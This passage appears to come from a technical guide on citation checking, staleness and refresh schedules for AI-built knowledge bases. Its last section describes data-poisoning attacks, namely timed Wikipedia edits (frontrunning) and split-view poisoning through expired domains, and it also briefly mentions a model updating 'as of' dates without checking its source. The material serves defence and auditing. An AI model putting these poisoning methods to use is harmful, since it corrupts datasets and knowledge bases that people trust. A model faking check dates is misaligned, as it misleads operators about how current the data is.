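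Studies of Grokipedia have looked mainly at which sources it cites. Using data from September 2026, *Epistemic Substitution* compared 200 Grokipedia articles on core topics with their Wikipedia counterparts. Grokipedia's share of academic sources was lower in 88% of the pairs, its overall share of news sources was also lower, and it had fewer citations per thousand words. PolitiFact found several Instagram reels among the references for Grokipedia's article on Adele's song "Hello". *What did Elon change?* leaves to later research the question of whether Grokipedia's citations support its claims.

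### The Longterm Wiki's dashboard

The Longterm Wiki publishes a count of its own citation checks, which few reference sites do. These are the figures from its dashboard, with shares added:

| Verdict | Citations | Share of those checked | Share of all citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1,990 | 57.0% | 40.3% |
| Minor issues | 918 | 26.3% | 18.6% |
| Inaccurate | 284 | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Unsupported | 234 | 6.7% | 4.7% |
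| Not verifiable | 64 | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| Not yet checked | 1,445 | – | 29.3% |
| Total | 4,935 | | |

The dashboard's headline figure of 83% accurate citations counts those with minor issues as accurate. Of the 3,490 citations checked, 1,990 (57%) were accurate and another 918 had minor issues.

Which figure is fairer depends on what counts as minor. Rounding a staff number from 138 to 140 does little harm, but dropping "reportedly" from an accusation can do a lot. An operator who uses a "minor" category should define it in writing and publish both figures.

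Neither figure covers the 29% of citations that nobody had checked. The strict share for the whole site could be anywhere from 40%, if none of them were accurate, to 70%, if all of them were. The true share is probably closer to the 57% found so far, provided that the site did not check the easy pages first. For instance, pages that block automated requests may stay unchecked for longer and may differ from the rest.

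### How automated support checkers work

Automated checkers usually work in three stages. They first extract a claim and make it understandable on its own, for example by replacing "it" with "the Corran Institute". They then retrieve the passages of the cited document that seem closest to the claim. Finally, a model compares the claim with these passages and outputs a label such as "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information".

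*ProVe* applies this method to Wikidata. Wikidata's claims are already separate, but they are stored as triples, so one language model turns each triple into a sentence. Rule-based code extracts the text of the cited page and cuts it into passages of one or two segments. A second model scores each passage for relevance to the claim, and the program keeps the top five. A third model estimates how likely each of these is to support the claim, refute it or do neither, and a small classifier combines the estimates into a verdict on the whole page. *ProVe* checks only whether the page supports the claim, not whether the claim is true.

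*ProVe* judged 79.4% of references correctly overall, and 87.5% where the supporting text was in ordinary prose. The overall figure is less impressive than it looks. In the half of the data that *ProVe*'s developers used to test two rival systems, 158 references supported their claims and 25 did not, so a program that approved everything would have been right 86% of the time. One of the rivals, HybridFC, had the same accuracy. *ProVe* is better than either at telling good references from bad, but an operator needs to know how often it approves bad citations and how often it rejects good ones, which the accuracy figure doesn't show.

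Newer checkers replace most of the specialised parts with one large language model. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024) applies this to Wikidata and other data, and has the model compare each statement with supplied text instead of relying on what it learned in training. This restriction is essential for provenance because a model that learned the institute's staff count in training may otherwise approve a citation to a page that never mentions it.

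In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on checking claims against their cited sources. They used 624 pairs of claims and citations from one long report covering 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes, and deliberately introduced errors into about 60% of the claims. For example, one altered claim describes the Taylor series as a finite sum but cites a textbook that defines it as an infinite one.

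In the finished report, 98.4% of the links worked and 79.3% led to a page on the right subject, but only 18.4% of the pages supported the claim. The researchers chose these proportions to make the test hard, and the proportions are not typical of real reports. Still, they show that a checker that tests only for working links and relevant pages can pass most of a report's citations even when most of them don't support their claims.

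The eight models' F1 scores for factual support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75. F1 combines the share of a model's approvals that were correct with the share of good citations that it approved. For example, a model that approved 86 of the 115 good citations and 29 bad ones would score about 0.75. The differences between the models were within the margin of error, but the top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, cost about 23 times as much per decision as GPT-5-mini, which scored 0.71. Even with similar F1 scores, some models could approve more bad citations and others reject more good ones. All eight models are now old, and current ones may well do better.

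An operator also has to test a checker on the knowledge base where it will run. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a study of references that models invent, began with an automatic verifier that matched human judgements on only 46% of a hand-checked sample. It could not distinguish a work that doesn't exist from one missing from its databases. A model with web search then reviewed the 31,980 citations that the verifier had labelled fabricated or unverifiable, but not those it had labelled real. Accepting those without review had passed a test on earlier data but failed on the new collection. Hand checks must therefore include citations that the checker approved.

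### When the checker resembles the writer

If one model extracts a claim and a similar model checks it, the two may make the same mistake. They may both read extracted text that is missing a footnote, or misread a table whose columns have run together. They may also have learned the same wrong figure in training.

Suppose the extraction model gets 500 of the Corran knowledge base's 10,000 claims wrong. A checker that catches 80% of the errors leaves 100. If the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the extraction model and catches only 40% of these errors, 300 remain. The operator also sees 200 correct flags instead of 400, which makes the knowledge base look more accurate than it would with the better checker.

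It is hard to measure how often this happens. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) describes a knowledge base of 38 million statements taken from a model's memory. In its evaluation, human judges found 4 of 200 sampled statements false (2.0%), while a model with web search found 5 of 1,000 false (0.5%). The model may have been too lenient with another model's work, but with so few false statements, the difference could be chance.

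The test by Leung and colleagues has a related weakness. Six models labelled the citations, and a human reviewer confirmed their decisions wherever all six agreed. If all six made the same mistake, the reviewer might have missed it. The reviewer also settled 115 cases where the models disagreed about factual support, and individual models matched the reviewer's decision in only 43% to 67% of them. The reviewer clearly did not just follow any one model, but a shared mistake was least likely in these cases.

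Using a checking model from a different company helps somewhat, though models trained on similar web pages may still share errors. Changing the checker's input helps more. The program can provide an image of the original table instead of the extracted text, and leave out the first model's explanation, which might bias the checker. The checker should quote its evidence, and code should confirm that the quotation is in the stored copy. An operator can also plant errors, such as changing 140 to 150, and count how many the checker catches. Planted errors tend to be more clear-cut than natural ones, so this count probably overstates how many natural errors the checker would catch. Only a person reading the source can independently check for errors that both models share.

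### How many claims to check by hand

The number depends on whether the auditor wants to detect a problem or measure it. Suppose that 2% of citations are bad. The chance that a random one is good is 0.98, and the chance that *n* in a row are all good is 0.98 multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad citation, the auditor needs

$$1 - 0.98^n \geq 0.95$$

If 2% of citations are bad, an auditor must check at least 149 randomly chosen claims to have a 95% chance of finding one. At three minutes a claim, this takes about seven and a half hours. If the auditor finds none, some citations may still be bad, but a rate of 2% or more would probably have produced at least one in the sample. A rate of 1% requires 299 checks, and a rate of 5% requires 59. These figures assume that the auditor recognises every bad citation. For the 2% rate, an auditor who misses a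 fifth of them needs 186 checks.

Measuring the rate takes more work. If 48 claims in a random sample of 400 fail, the estimate is 12%, and the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{400}} \approx 0.032$$

or about 3 percentage points either way. The true rate is then probably between 9% and 15%. Checking 400 claims takes 20 hours. Halving the margin would take four times as many checks, or 80 hours.

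The size of the knowledge base hardly affects either calculation. A sample of 400 claims is about as informative for a knowledge base of a million claims as for one of 10,000, so large size is not a reason to skip the hand check.

### Correcting for the checker's mistakes

A program can check all 10,000 claims, but the share it flags isn't the share that is bad. Suppose it flags 15%, close to the 14.8% of checked citations that the Longterm Wiki lists as inaccurate or unsupported. Suppose also that hand checks have shown that the program catches 80% of bad citations and clears 95% of good ones. If *p* is the true share of bad citations, the flags consist of 80% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones:

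$$0.15 = 0.80p + 0.05(1 - p)$$

Solving for *p* gives

$$p = \frac{0.15 + 0.95 - 1}{0.80 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.10}{0.75} \approx 0.13$$

About 1,333 of the 10,000 citations are therefore bad. The program has flagged 1,067 of them, along with 433 good ones. An operator who deleted every flagged claim would lose 433 sound claims and still have 267 bad citations.

The result depends heavily on the share of good citations that the program clears. If that share is 90% instead of 95%, the same 15% of flags implies a true rate of only 7%. At 85%, false alarms alone would account for every flag. If an operator measured the 95% on 200 good citations, it would have a margin of error of 3 points, and that alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 17%.

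A simpler method is to hand-check 100 flagged and 100 cleared claims from the current run. If 71 of the flagged claims and 3 of the cleared ones are bad, the overall rate is 0.15 × 0.71 + 0.85 × 0.03, or about 13%. This takes ten hours and does not depend on error rates from an earlier test. The 3 in 100 is a rough figure, but it applies to 85% of the knowledge base, so any spare time is best spent checking more cleared claims.

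When people check only the claims that a program flags, the number of errors they confirm is a minimum, because the program may have missed others. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, used a program to search for contradictions between 700 random facts from English Wikipedia and the rest of the encyclopedia. It flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed that 23 of them, or 3.3% of the sample, were inconsistent. The researchers rightly present this rate as a lower bound. If just 2% of the other 656 facts were also inconsistent, there would be about 13 more, and the rate would be 5.1%.

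A program that checks whether articles agree with one another can direct a human auditor to likely errors, though it doesn't check whether the articles' sources support them. Eight experienced Wikipedia editors found about 65% more inconsistencies in the same time when they used such a program.

### Sampling by source, age and importance

A purely random sample can easily miss a bad source. If a report supplied 60 of the 10,000 claims, a random sample of 400 has about a 9% chance of containing none of them. For a source with ten claims, the chance is about two in three. Many references can fail together, as with Piscopo and colleagues' census link, so the auditor should list the sources and take at least a few claims from each of the larger ones. If a source's claims came from many pages, the auditor should sample more than one page, because a single extraction fault may affect every claim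 from a page.

Claims rewritten many times have had more chances to lose the right link, and claims with old retrieval dates may be outdated. To check support, the auditor should compare an old claim with the stored copy rather than today's page, because a change at the source would otherwise look like an extraction error. The sample should also include new claims whenever the operator changes the extraction model, since a fault in the new version will appear there first.

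A claim's importance is the harm that an error in it would do. Accusations against named people and medical doses deserve far more checks than their share of all claims would justify, and an operator may want to check every one. How often people read a page is also a reasonable guide to how much to check it.

Once some groups get extra checks, the auditor must weight the results by the size of each group. Suppose that the Corran audit produces these results:

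| Group | Claims | Checked | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High importance | 500 | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| Not checked for over a year | 2,500 | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All others | 7,000 | 100 | 12 | 12% |

Of the 400 claims checked, 36 (9%) failed, but half the checks went to a group that makes up only 5% of the knowledge base. Applying each group's failure rate to the whole group gives estimates of 10, 500 and 840 bad claims, or 13.5% of the knowledge base. The margin of error is about 5 points instead of 3 because the largest group received only 100 checks, but the auditor knows much more about the claims that could do the most harm.

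After a failure, the auditor should check more claims from the same source and the same version of the extraction model to see whether the fault is isolated. The auditor should leave these extra checks out of the estimate of the overall rate, because they were chosen on suspicion. It also helps to set a limit on failures in advance, as Wikipedia's editors did for translators from OKA, an organisation whose contributors use language models. According to 404 Media, a translator who receives four correct warnings within six months for text that fails verification faces a block. An operator could suspend a model version or a source after a fixed number of failures.

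## Using retrieval dates to find and refresh stale entries

A claim can pass every check against its stored copy and still be out of date. The March copy of the annual report will always support the figure of 140 staff, even if the Corran Institute has hired more people since. To find such claims, the software has to calculate each copy's age from its retrieval date and check the source again.

### Four ways an entry ages

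| What happens | Corran example | What a new fetch shows |
|---|---|---|
| The page disappears | The institute deletes the report | An error, or a redirect to the home page |
| The page changes | The institute replaces 140 with 155 | A different content hash |
| The world changes and the page does not | The institute hires 15 people and leaves the report alone | The same hash |
| Somebody retracts or corrects the source | The institute announces elsewhere that the table counted some staff twice | Often the same hash |

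A program can use retrieval dates to list the pages that have gone unchecked for longest. The dates alone don't show whether a page has changed or been deleted, but fetching the pages again reveals most deletions and changes. If a page has gone, an auditor can also use its retrieval date to choose which archived version to request, in this case the one closest to 3 March.

When the world has changed but the page hasn't, fetching the page again makes an outdated claim look current. Only a newer source or a preset expiry date will draw attention to the claim. Finding retractions also requires a separate lookup. A claim from a retracted source isn't strictly stale, because it was probably wrong from the start, but the retrieval date still shows whether the ingester fetched the source before or after the retraction notice appeared.

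### Four dates for one claim

Suppose that today is 15 September 2026. Yesterday the ingester fetched a funder's directory of research organisations, which gives the Corran Institute 110 staff. The knowledge base now has two figures:

| | Funder's directory | Annual report |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 110 | 140 |
| Date the figure applies to | 30 September 2023 | 31 December 2025 |
| Publication date | January 2025 | February 2026 |
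| Retrieval date | 14 September 2026 | 3 March 2026 |
| Date of last check | 14 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 |

A program that keeps whichever figure has the newest retrieval date will replace 140 with 110, which is three years old. Comparing publication dates would give the right answer here but not always, because a 2026 report can reprint a 2019 survey. The software should choose between two figures for the same thing by comparing the dates they apply to. A figure without that date shouldn't replace one that has it.

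The retrieval date of a stored copy never changes, while the date of the last check changes each time a person or program confirms that the source still supports the claim. A record needs both dates to show which version the model read and how recently that version was compared with the live page.

The wording of a claim also affects whether it goes stale. "The Corran Institute has 140 staff" goes out of date with the next hire, but "had 140 staff at the end of 2025" stays true. Writing the date into the sentence is the easiest way to keep a claim accurate, although a reader who wants today's number still needs a newer source.

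### How fast pages disappear

*When Online Content Disappears*, a Pew Research Center study (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024), took about 91,000 pages for each year from 2013 to 2023 from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and requested them again in October and November 2023. A quarter no longer opened. Of all the pages, 16% were missing from sites that still worked, and 9% were on domains that no longer worked. The study could not open 38% of the pages from 2013, 22% of those from 2021 and 8% of those from 2023. Among a million links in the reference sections of English Wikipedia, 11% were dead.

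These figures are conservative because Chapekis and colleagues counted a page as lost only if its domain had gone or the server returned one of nine error codes. A "page not found" notice sent with a success code counted as a working page. In newer data on cited sources, Zhang found that 11.8% of URLs were dead by status code. The share rose to 16.0% after adding error notices, substitute pages and domains parked by a reseller, so a check of status codes alone would have missed about a quarter of the losses.

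Other samples decay much faster than Pew's. For *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (2024), Garg, Alam and colleagues tested 27.3 million URLs that the Internet Archive had saved between 1996 and 2021, and only 35% were still active in 2023. Half of all the URLs stopped working within two years. Home pages had a half-life of nine years, but deeper pages, which supply most of a knowledge base's claims, had a half-life of only one. The two teams drew on different archives and may have counted errors differently, so an operator would do better to measure the loss among its own sources. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) puts the turnover of URLs on German university websites at about 27% a year.

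Content behind a dead link may still survive in an archive. Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) compares Pew's 5.4 million URLs with the Wayback Machine. About 26% were dead, but the archive held copies of more than half of these, so 10% of all the URLs were dead and had no copy there. It had saved only about 38% of the dead general pages from 2013. Coverage is much better for recent years, partly because the Internet Archive had loaded data from Common Crawl, the source of Pew's sample.

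### How fast pages change

Changed content is harder to measure because a failed fetch can look like a change. Most of the apparent changes in Zhang's data were failed fetches. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) avoids this problem by following a catalogue instead of the open web. The catalogue lists servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. Of the entries present at the start of a period, 3.3% had a new description after 30 days and 6.9% after 89 days. The descriptions are short technical texts, so these rates may not apply to news or company pages.

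The study also shows that an operator can underestimate the work by relying on the 30-day share. In a catalogue of 19,000 entries, that share implies about 20 changed descriptions a day, but the actual number was 38.7. The share leaves out entries that arrived during the period and counts an entry that changed three times only once. To plan for rechecks, an operator should count hash mismatches per day.

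### What outdated documents do to answers

A store often holds both old and new versions of a fact, and similarity search can't identify the current one. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this with Wikidata facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as an athlete's team. For questions about the current value, the top result was outdated 53% of the time.

Better ranking did not solve the problem. In one set-up, the current version ranked first for 99% of questions, with older versions below it. Given those results, the small model Qwen2.5 14B answered only 32.7% of the questions correctly, and GLM-4.6 answered 68.4%. Adding the year to each statement raised these figures to 98.3% and 95.7%. Removing the old versions from the store worked about as well, even without dates.

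Dates helped much less in an earlier test, *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which used questions built from facts that changed between monthly snapshots of Wikipedia. The models saw the current date and the date of each document's last edit, and were told to prefer the newest information. Given the right passage and two irrelevant ones, Llama 3.1 70B answered 93% of questions correctly and 4% wrongly, and declined the rest. When an outdated version of the right passage replaced one of the irrelevant ones, the model answered 81% correctly and 14% wrongly.

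The kind of date may explain part of the difference. Murshed's years marked when each value applied, whereas a last-edit date shows only when someone last changed the article. The HoH test also used models from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

Ouyang and colleagues tried two common remedies. Putting the newest passage first raised Llama 70B's accuracy to 88% but lowered the smaller Qwen2.5 7B's from 54% to 41%. Weighting the search towards recent documents cut the share of searches with an outdated document in the top five results from 88% to 50%, but also cut the share with a current one from 87% to 70%.

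The harder case is a store that holds only the old document. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform rules, including the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies. They took questions that a model answered correctly by itself and added one outdated document. A Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model 37%. When the models were instructed to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. The models' size and age don't fully explain this, since GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

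In one test, models read the same old document with today's date set either before or after the rule changed. The date alone made little difference. When the prompt also included the date the old rule stopped applying, Qwen 72B switched to the right answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 70B did so in 47 or all 50, depending on the format.

The results of Murshed and of Ahmed and colleagues are compatible. A model can pick the later of two dated versions, but a single document from 2019 doesn't show whether anything has replaced it, so someone has to record the end date. *NuggetIndex* (2026) describes a store that gives each fact a period of validity and a status such as active or contested. On one test, only 1% of its answers contained conflicting facts. On another, a rival system that kept only the latest snapshot had even fewer conflicts, but it retrieved none of the facts it needed.

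The search program must also use the end date. Murshed tried Graphiti, a memory system for AI agents, which correctly marked 157 of 179 superseded facts as invalid. Its default search did not use the marks and put the current value first for only 35% of questions. The share rose to 83% when the search used them.

### How often to refetch

Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, worked out how much of a collection stays current under a given schedule. They assume that a page changes at random, at an average rate of *r* changes per day. The probability that a copy *a* days old still matches the page is then

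$$P(\text{current}) = e^{-ra}$$

If the ingester fetches every page once every *I* days, the copies at any moment have ages spread evenly from 0 to *I*. Averaging over those ages gives the share that is current:

$$\frac{1}{I}\int_0^I e^{-ra}\,da = \frac{1-e^{-rI}}{rI}$$

Suppose that the Corran knowledge base's 2,000 pages each change once per 180 days on average, so *r* = 1/180. A copy 90 days old is current with probability e^(−0.5), or 0.61. For the whole collection, the schedules compare like this:

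| Refetch every | Fetches a day | Share current | Outdated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 5 | 43% | 1,144 |
| 180 days | 11 | 63% | 736 |
| 90 days | 22 | 79% | 426 |
| 30 days | 67 | 92% | 158 |
| 7 days | 286 | 98% | 38 |

If an ingester fetches pages exactly as often as they change, only 63% of its copies are current, because it doesn't pick up a change until its next visit and some pages change twice between visits. This assumes it works through a fixed list. If it picks a random page each time, the share falls to 50%.

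Zhang's simple program needed 1.6 seconds per page, so 286 fetches take less than eight minutes, and the weekly schedule is practical for a small knowledge base. Checking the changed pages takes longer. On average 11 of the 2,000 pages change each day, and with five claims per page, about 55 claims need rechecking. A person who spends three minutes on each claim would need nearly three hours a day.

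### Pages that change at different rates

Cho and Garcia-Molina proved the counterintuitive result that, for a fixed number of fetches, fetching all pages equally often always keeps more copies current than fetching each page in proportion to how often it changes.

Suppose half of the 2,000 pages change every 10 days, half change every 360 days, and the ingester makes 67 fetches a day. Fetching every page every 30 days keeps 64% of copies current. A schedule proportional to how often pages change visits the fast pages every 15 days and the slow ones every 555 days, and keeps only 51% current. Nearly all its fetches go to pages that soon change again, while the slow pages, which are easy to keep current, go stale. The best schedule visits the fast pages every 19 days and the slow ones every 68 days, and keeps 68% current. With fewer fetches, the best schedule stops fetching the fastest-changing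 pages.

Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick (2026), in *ChurnBench*, seem to recommend the opposite. They simulated a company's software licences and refreshed each kind of data every 1, 7 or 30 days, depending on how fast it changed. After 28 days, stale data caused 4 wrong answers out of 180, compared with 45 without the schedule. All four errors came from prices, which were refreshed every 7 days. Contract terms were 29 days old but caused no errors, since they hardly ever changed.

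The two results are compatible. Singh and colleagues had no fixed number of fetches to share out, so refreshing the fast data daily didn't limit how often they could refresh the slow data. An operator with spare capacity can follow their advice and set intervals by the measured rate of change, but one who is short of fetches should avoid using them on pages that change all the time. For an important claim from such a page, a live lookup when somebody asks is better than a stored copy.

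### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that changes are random and independent. Cho and Garcia-Molina checked this by fetching about 720,000 pages from 270 popular sites daily for four months in 1999, and the intervals between changes fitted the assumption well. But daily visits couldn't show how often a page changed within a day, and four months was too short to measure how often rarely changing pages change. *An Adaptive Model for Optimizing Performance of an Incremental Web Crawler* cites later evidence that most changes happen during US working hours.

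Annual reports come out on a fairly predictable schedule, so one fetch shortly after each year's publication keeps an entry current. Using the formula would spread the same effort over months when nothing changes. Pages on the same site are also not independent, because a redesign can change every URL overnight.

The rate of change is itself an estimate. If ten monthly checks find a page changed four times, dividing 300 days by four gives one change per 75 days. This underestimates the rate, because two changes within a month count as one. Setting the share of months without a change, 6 in 10, equal to e^(−30*r*), where *r* is the number of changes per day, gives one change per 59 days. If every check had found a change, the data would show only that the checks were too far apart.

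"Current" here means that the copy matches the page. The share of sound claims can be higher than the formula gives, because a changed page may still support the claim, for example if the only change was a new photograph. It can also be lower, because a page that nobody updates still matches its copy after the claim has gone out of date.

### A recheck routine

The Longterm Wiki collects new material every day but does not automatically refresh content it fetched earlier, according to the site. A citation that its checker marked accurate may therefore refer to a page that has since changed.

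A recheck interval for each kind of claim is a better start than one interval for everything. These values are reasonable until an operator has measured its own sources:

| Kind of claim | Example | When to recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fact | The date of a treaty | Yearly, mainly to test the link |
| Periodic figure | Staff at the end of the year | A month after the next report is due |
| Holder of a post | The institute's director | Monthly |
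| Price | The fee for a course | Weekly |
| Research finding | A result from a journal article | Weekly retraction lookup, page yearly |

The software should spread out the due dates. If the ingester fetched all 2,000 pages on one day in March, a fixed interval makes them all due on the same day again. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) describes the same problem for search engines, which must have enough machines to handle the busiest moment.

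When a page is due, the ingester fetches it and compares the hash of its extracted text with the stored one. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), which tracks the pages that chatbots cite, sorts results into unchanged, changed and unknown. If a page is "unknown", the ingester should keep the existing date of the last check and try again later.

If the text has changed, the program looks for the cited passage. If the passage and its surrounding table or paragraph are intact, the program keeps the claim. Otherwise, a model or a person rereads the page and may give the claim a new link or mark it "outdated", which means that the source supported it at the time but no longer does. An auditor should distinguish "outdated" from "wrong", because an outdated claim suggests a problem with the refresh schedule, while a wrong one suggests a problem with the extraction model.

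Finding the old claim that a new one replaces is difficult because similar wording doesn't show whether two claims agree. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) gives the example of a service that moves from port 8000 to port 8080. The two sentences differ by one digit, and on average such contradictions resemble the original more closely than paraphrases do. A program that merges similar sentences would treat the claim that the Corran Institute has 155 staff as a repetition of the claim that it has 140. It should instead match claims by subject (the Corran Institute) and property (number of staff), then compare their values and dates.

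In April 2027, after the expiry date in the original record, the ingester finds the institute's report for 2026, and the old claim becomes:

```
claim_id:       C-009412
claim:          The Corran Institute has 140 staff.
describes:      2025-12-31
retrieved_at:   2026-03-03T06:10:00Z
last_checked:   2027-04-01T06:10:00Z
verdict:        outdated
valid_until:    unknown, before 2026-12-31
superseded_by:  C-011806 (155 staff, describes 2026-12-31)
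```

The old claim stays in the knowledge base for questions about 2025, but the search program leaves it out of answers about the present. The annual report for 2025 hasn't changed, so only the expiry date prompted the search.

### Retractions and corrections

A journal that retracts an article usually marks it on its own website, where a new fetch would reveal the change. But the ingester may have copied the article from the author's home page or a repository, where it can stay online unmarked for years. Murshed's benchmark excludes retractions because a notice that an earlier statement was wrong works differently from an ordinary update.

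A knowledge base can catch retracted research articles by storing each article's DOI, a permanent identifier that most journals assign, and looking it up regularly. Crossref, the main registry of DOIs for scholarly work, took over the Retraction Watch database in 2023 and lets anyone download it. A program can compare that list with every DOI in the knowledge base each week. A match should put all claims from the article on hold until a person has read the retraction notice, since some retractions concern invented data and others a dispute between authors. Articles without a DOI have to be searched for by title, which produces more false matches.

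The lookup covers only sources that the knowledge base cites directly. If the ingester fetched a newspaper report of the finding, the record holds no DOI to match. The ingester can close part of this gap by following the newspaper's link to the original article and storing that article's DOI as the origin of the claim.

Corrections are more common and less visible. A newspaper may fix a number in the text and add a note at the foot of the article. The hash will change, but a text extractor that strips footers may remove the note, so the auditor can't see why the number changed. Outside journals and newspapers, there is often no record of corrections or withdrawals to look up. If the Corran Institute withdraws a figure in a press notice, the ingester will detect the withdrawal only if it reads press notices.

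### Updating the date without rereading the page

The most damaging mistake in a refresh routine is to let a script set the date of the last check to today whenever a URL returns a success code, without comparing the text. If the entry gives 140 staff and the page now gives 155, the entry will read "140 staff, checked 1 September", which is false. The new date also takes the claim off the list of entries due for a recheck, where the old date would have kept it.

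If an operator updates every retrieval date monthly without checking whether the source pages have changed, the database will hide its stale entries. When pages change on average once every 180 days, 87% will have changed at least once after a year, but every date will be less than a month old and the operator's report will show no problems. A language model can make the same mistake when it edits a page and changes "as of March" to "as of September" without checking the source.

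Counting overdue entries may not reveal that scheduled refreshes have stopped. In the simulation by Singh and colleagues, the count of expired items was zero with or without the refresh schedule, because switching off the schedule also switched off the expiry test. They recommend recording when the system actually refreshed each kind of data.

The program should be able to update a claim's last-check date only if it also records the reason: a matching hash, the cited passage found again in the new text, or a new verdict from a named model or person. An auditor can test this by opening the source pages for 50 claims with recent check dates. If several pages changed before the recorded check and nobody noticed, the dates are unreliable, and the operator should restore each claim's last date that was supported by evidence.

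## What the fields do and do not do against poisoned inputs

A refresh routine brings in whatever the sources have published since the last visit, including anything somebody has planted there. How much the provenance record helps against a planted falsehood depends mainly on when it appeared.

| When the falsehood enters | Source | URL | Retrieval date | Content hash | Stored copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
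| Before retrieval, and it stays | Lets the operator refuse a known bad publisher | Groups pages on the same domain | Shows what else arrived at that time | No help, since it matches the false text | Keeps the false page as evidence |
| Briefly around retrieval | Little help, since the publisher is normally reliable | Shows where to fetch again | Identifies the version in the page's history | Differs at the next fetch | Shows the false text after its removal |
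| After retrieval, at the same address | Wrong if the address has a new owner | Leads readers to the false page | Shows that the copy is older than the change | Reveals the change | Keeps the genuine text |
| Inside the store | Shows whom to ask for the original | Shows where to fetch a clean copy | Shows which version to ask for | Reveals an altered copy, if the attacker can't replace the hash too | May itself be false |

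The fields alone can't expose a page that was false from the start. They help more when the false text was on the page only briefly, because a later fetch returns different text. If the page turns false after the fetch, the stored copy still holds the claim's original evidence. An attacker with write access to the store can change a claim, a copy or the record itself.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that brief edits and changed addresses could poison the datasets used to train AI models. Training datasets differ from knowledge bases, but both take in web content in bulk, and nobody reads most of it.

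### A false edit that lasts ten minutes

Suppose somebody edits a public wiki's article on the Corran Institute to give 14 staff instead of 140, and another editor restores the number ten minutes later. An ingester that fetches the article once a day at a random time has a probability of 10/1,440, or 0.7%, of catching the false version. If the ingester always fetches at a time the vandal knows, the vandal can make the edit just before it, and the probability is close to 1. Readers can work out a fixed schedule from exact retrieval times, so the operator of a knowledge base that displays them should vary the time of each fetch.

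When a fetch happens to capture the false figure, the source, URL and date are all correct, and the hash matches the stored copy. A second fetch a day later returns 140 and a different hash, which exposes the edit. On a 90-day schedule, however, the false figure could stay in the knowledge base for three months. It therefore makes sense to fetch every changed page again the next day, at another random time, before accepting the change. About 11 of the Corran knowledge base's 2,000 pages change each day, so this would add about 11 fetches a day and delay each update by a day.

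The confirming fetch matters most against a persistent vandal. If someone made the same ten-minute edit every day for a year and the wiki's editors didn't step in, the chance that at least one random fetch picked up the edit would be 92%. The chance that a fetch and its confirmation both picked it up would be under 2% over the year.

Carlini and colleagues call the timed version of this attack frontrunning. They studied it on Wikipedia, which asks developers to use its snapshots (complete copies of the site) instead of crawling the live site. English Wikipedia starts a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month, and its software copied the articles in a predictable order. A false edit made just before the software reaches an article stays in that snapshot permanently, even if the live article is corrected within minutes.

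Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves. They used Wikipedia's public records, including 18 months of edits, and found that they could usually predict to within about half an hour when the software would copy an article. About 32% of reversions took more than an hour. From these figures, they estimated that a timed edit would have survived into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They note that blocked accounts and limits on editing would keep a real attacker well below these shares. However, an attacker targeting a single article needs to succeed only once.

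Two defences have been proposed for Wikipedia snapshots. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, and vandalism took an average of 2.5 hours to detect, about 90% of articles would be safe from a randomly chosen edit. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Lengthening that wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither defence does much to protect articles that few people watch, or to stop edits that look right to the people watching.

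### The same address under a new owner

Many image datasets contain web addresses and captions but not the pictures. Anyone training a model downloads the pictures later, perhaps years after the curator looked at them. An attacker can arrange for that download to return something different from what the curator saw, which Carlini and colleagues call split-view poisoning. The simplest way is to buy an expired domain.

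In the datasets the researchers list, between 0.09% and 6.48% of the data was on expired domains, and older datasets generally had more. For $60 a year, somebody could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or some 40,000 of its about 400 million images. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains, because collecting the addresses had taken nearly a year. An attacker could have bought those domains for under $1,000.

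The researchers bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests to find out whether anyone still downloaded the datasets. They returned an error to every visitor, so they poisoned nothing. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a separate simulation, they replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model on the result. The model misclassified the chosen picture in 60% of trials, so an attacker would need to control far less than 0.01% of the images.

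The researchers also looked for signs that somebody had already done this. By August 2022, about 183 million of LAION-400M's images had changed since its release. They examined a few thousand of the affected domains, including the 700 with the most changed images, and none appeared malicious. In a smaller dataset, CC3M, only one domain had changed both its images and its owner, and the new owner was just using it to show advertisements.

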